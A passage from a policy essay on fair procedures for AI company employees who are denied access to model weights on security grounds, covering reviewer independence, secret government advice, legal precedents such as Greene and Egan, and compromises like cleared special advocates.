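| | Contractor's employee | AI company's employee now | A scheme the company could adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Written, for each allegation | Usually none required | Written, with the criterion and the facts |
| Time to answer | 20 days | None guaranteed | 15 days, with access suspended |
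| Evidence | Documents and cross-examination, with exceptions | Little without a lawsuit | Documents, and written questions to witnesses |
| Decision-maker | A judge, then an appeal board | Whoever the company chooses | A reviewer from outside the security team |
| Time to decide | No fixed limit | No limit | 60 days in all |
| The job | Employer may dismiss | Employer may dismiss | Reassignment on the same pay, unless there was serious misconduct |
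| Past decisions | Published without names | None | A yearly digest without names |

The choice of reviewer probably matters most. A security chief who has spent a month building a case will struggle to judge it fairly, and a research director may want to keep a star researcher whatever the risk. A retired judge or outside arbitrator would have neither problem, as long as the company cannot replace them for decisions it dislikes.

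A thief could learn from written reasons how the company caught him. To limit the harm, the company can suspend his access before sending the reasons. It can also tell him which files he copied without describing the software that detected the copying.

It is harder for a company than for the Pentagon to publish its decisions without revealing whom they concern. If only 100 people can copy the model weights, colleagues will recognise "a researcher who started a chip company with her brother" even without a name. Several companies could combine their decisions in one digest and change the identifying details. They should not share the names with each other, because a mistake at one company could then keep someone out of the whole industry.

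The scheme would also need to be part of the employment contract. If the company could withdraw it at will, an employee would be most likely to lose it during a bitter dispute, when she needed it.

### When the government privately advises against someone

None of this works well if the company itself does not know the reasons, as would happen under the recommendation-only arrangement that Just Security proposes. Suppose the company asks an agency about the engineer and the agency advises against her. The former classmate she messages every month may work for Chinese intelligence, or the agency may have confused him with another man of the same name.

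If the classmate is a spy, the argument for secrecy is strong. The agency may know about him only because someone in his office told it. If the engineer hears that he is the problem, she may innocently ask him about it, and his superiors will look for the informant. If the agency had to reveal such information, it would stop advising companies, and the engineer would keep her access to the weights while a foreign service cultivated her. If the company finds her other work on the same pay, she also loses much less than Greene did. Annenberg Classroom's *Government Employment Can Be Denied Without Hearing* recounts a 1961 case in which the Supreme Court let a military commander bar a cook from her workplace without a hearing. The majority stressed that the cook could still work elsewhere.

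If the agency has confused her classmate with another man, she is in Greene's position. Greene could explain whose friends the communists were and why he had visited the embassy. She could clear up the confusion in minutes if anyone mentioned her classmate. In some respects she is worse off, as Greene at least had a list of allegations and a letter from the Secretary of the Navy. The agency can tell her that the company made the decision, and the company can say it followed the agency's advice. If she applies to a rival, it may ask the same agency and get the same answer, which could shut her out of frontier AI as Greene was shut out of aeronautics.

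The law does not clearly settle which argument should win. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI, mentions help with vetting but not secret evidence, so the engineer could argue that nobody has given the explicit authorisation that *Greene* requires. The government would reply that it took nothing from her, since the company was free to ignore its advice. That is formally true, but the company would feel strong pressure to follow the advice. The government might also rely on *Egan*. The weights are not classified, but in 2013 a federal appeals court applied *Egan* to Pentagon employees in sensitive jobs that required no access to classified information.

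Several compromises would help, though each fails in some cases:

- *An identity check.* Before advising against anyone, the agency confirms birth dates, addresses and the original Chinese characters of names. This costs little and reveals nothing to her, but catches only mistakes about who someone is.
- *A summary.* "A foreign contact" is too vague for the engineer to answer, since she has dozens. "A former classmate in the city government" is specific enough, but it exposes the informant.
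- *A cleared advocate.* Britain uses special advocates in some immigration cases. These lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the person, but generally cannot discuss the case with them afterwards. An advocate who interviewed the engineer at length before opening the file could notice that the classmate was the wrong age. The advocate could not ask her about a meeting that only the file mentioned.
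- *A signature and an expiry date.* The head of the agency signs each negative recommendation, as for contractors when the evidence is secret, and it lapses after six months unless someone reviews it. This would discourage lazy recommendations but not an agency head who wanted to punish a critic.

Combining all four seems defensible for the few people who can copy the weights. The agency would give a summary whenever it safely could, and otherwise use an advocate. Some innocent people would still lose a role without learning why, which is a reason to protect their pay and keep the number of such roles small.

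Most of this depends on the government, but the company decides how to respond to the advice. It can treat the advice as grounds to suspend access and investigate, not as proof of disloyalty, and promise never to dismiss anyone on the advice alone. It should also tell the engineer that the advice exists, if the agency allows this. If it falsely tells her that her team is reorganising, and she later sues, a jury may infer discrimination from the false explanation.

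The company can also set its terms before it asks the agency about any employee. If the agency will not check identities or let an advocate see the file, the company has to decide whether an answer it cannot test is worth having. It can more easily do without that answer if no employee acting alone can copy the model weights.
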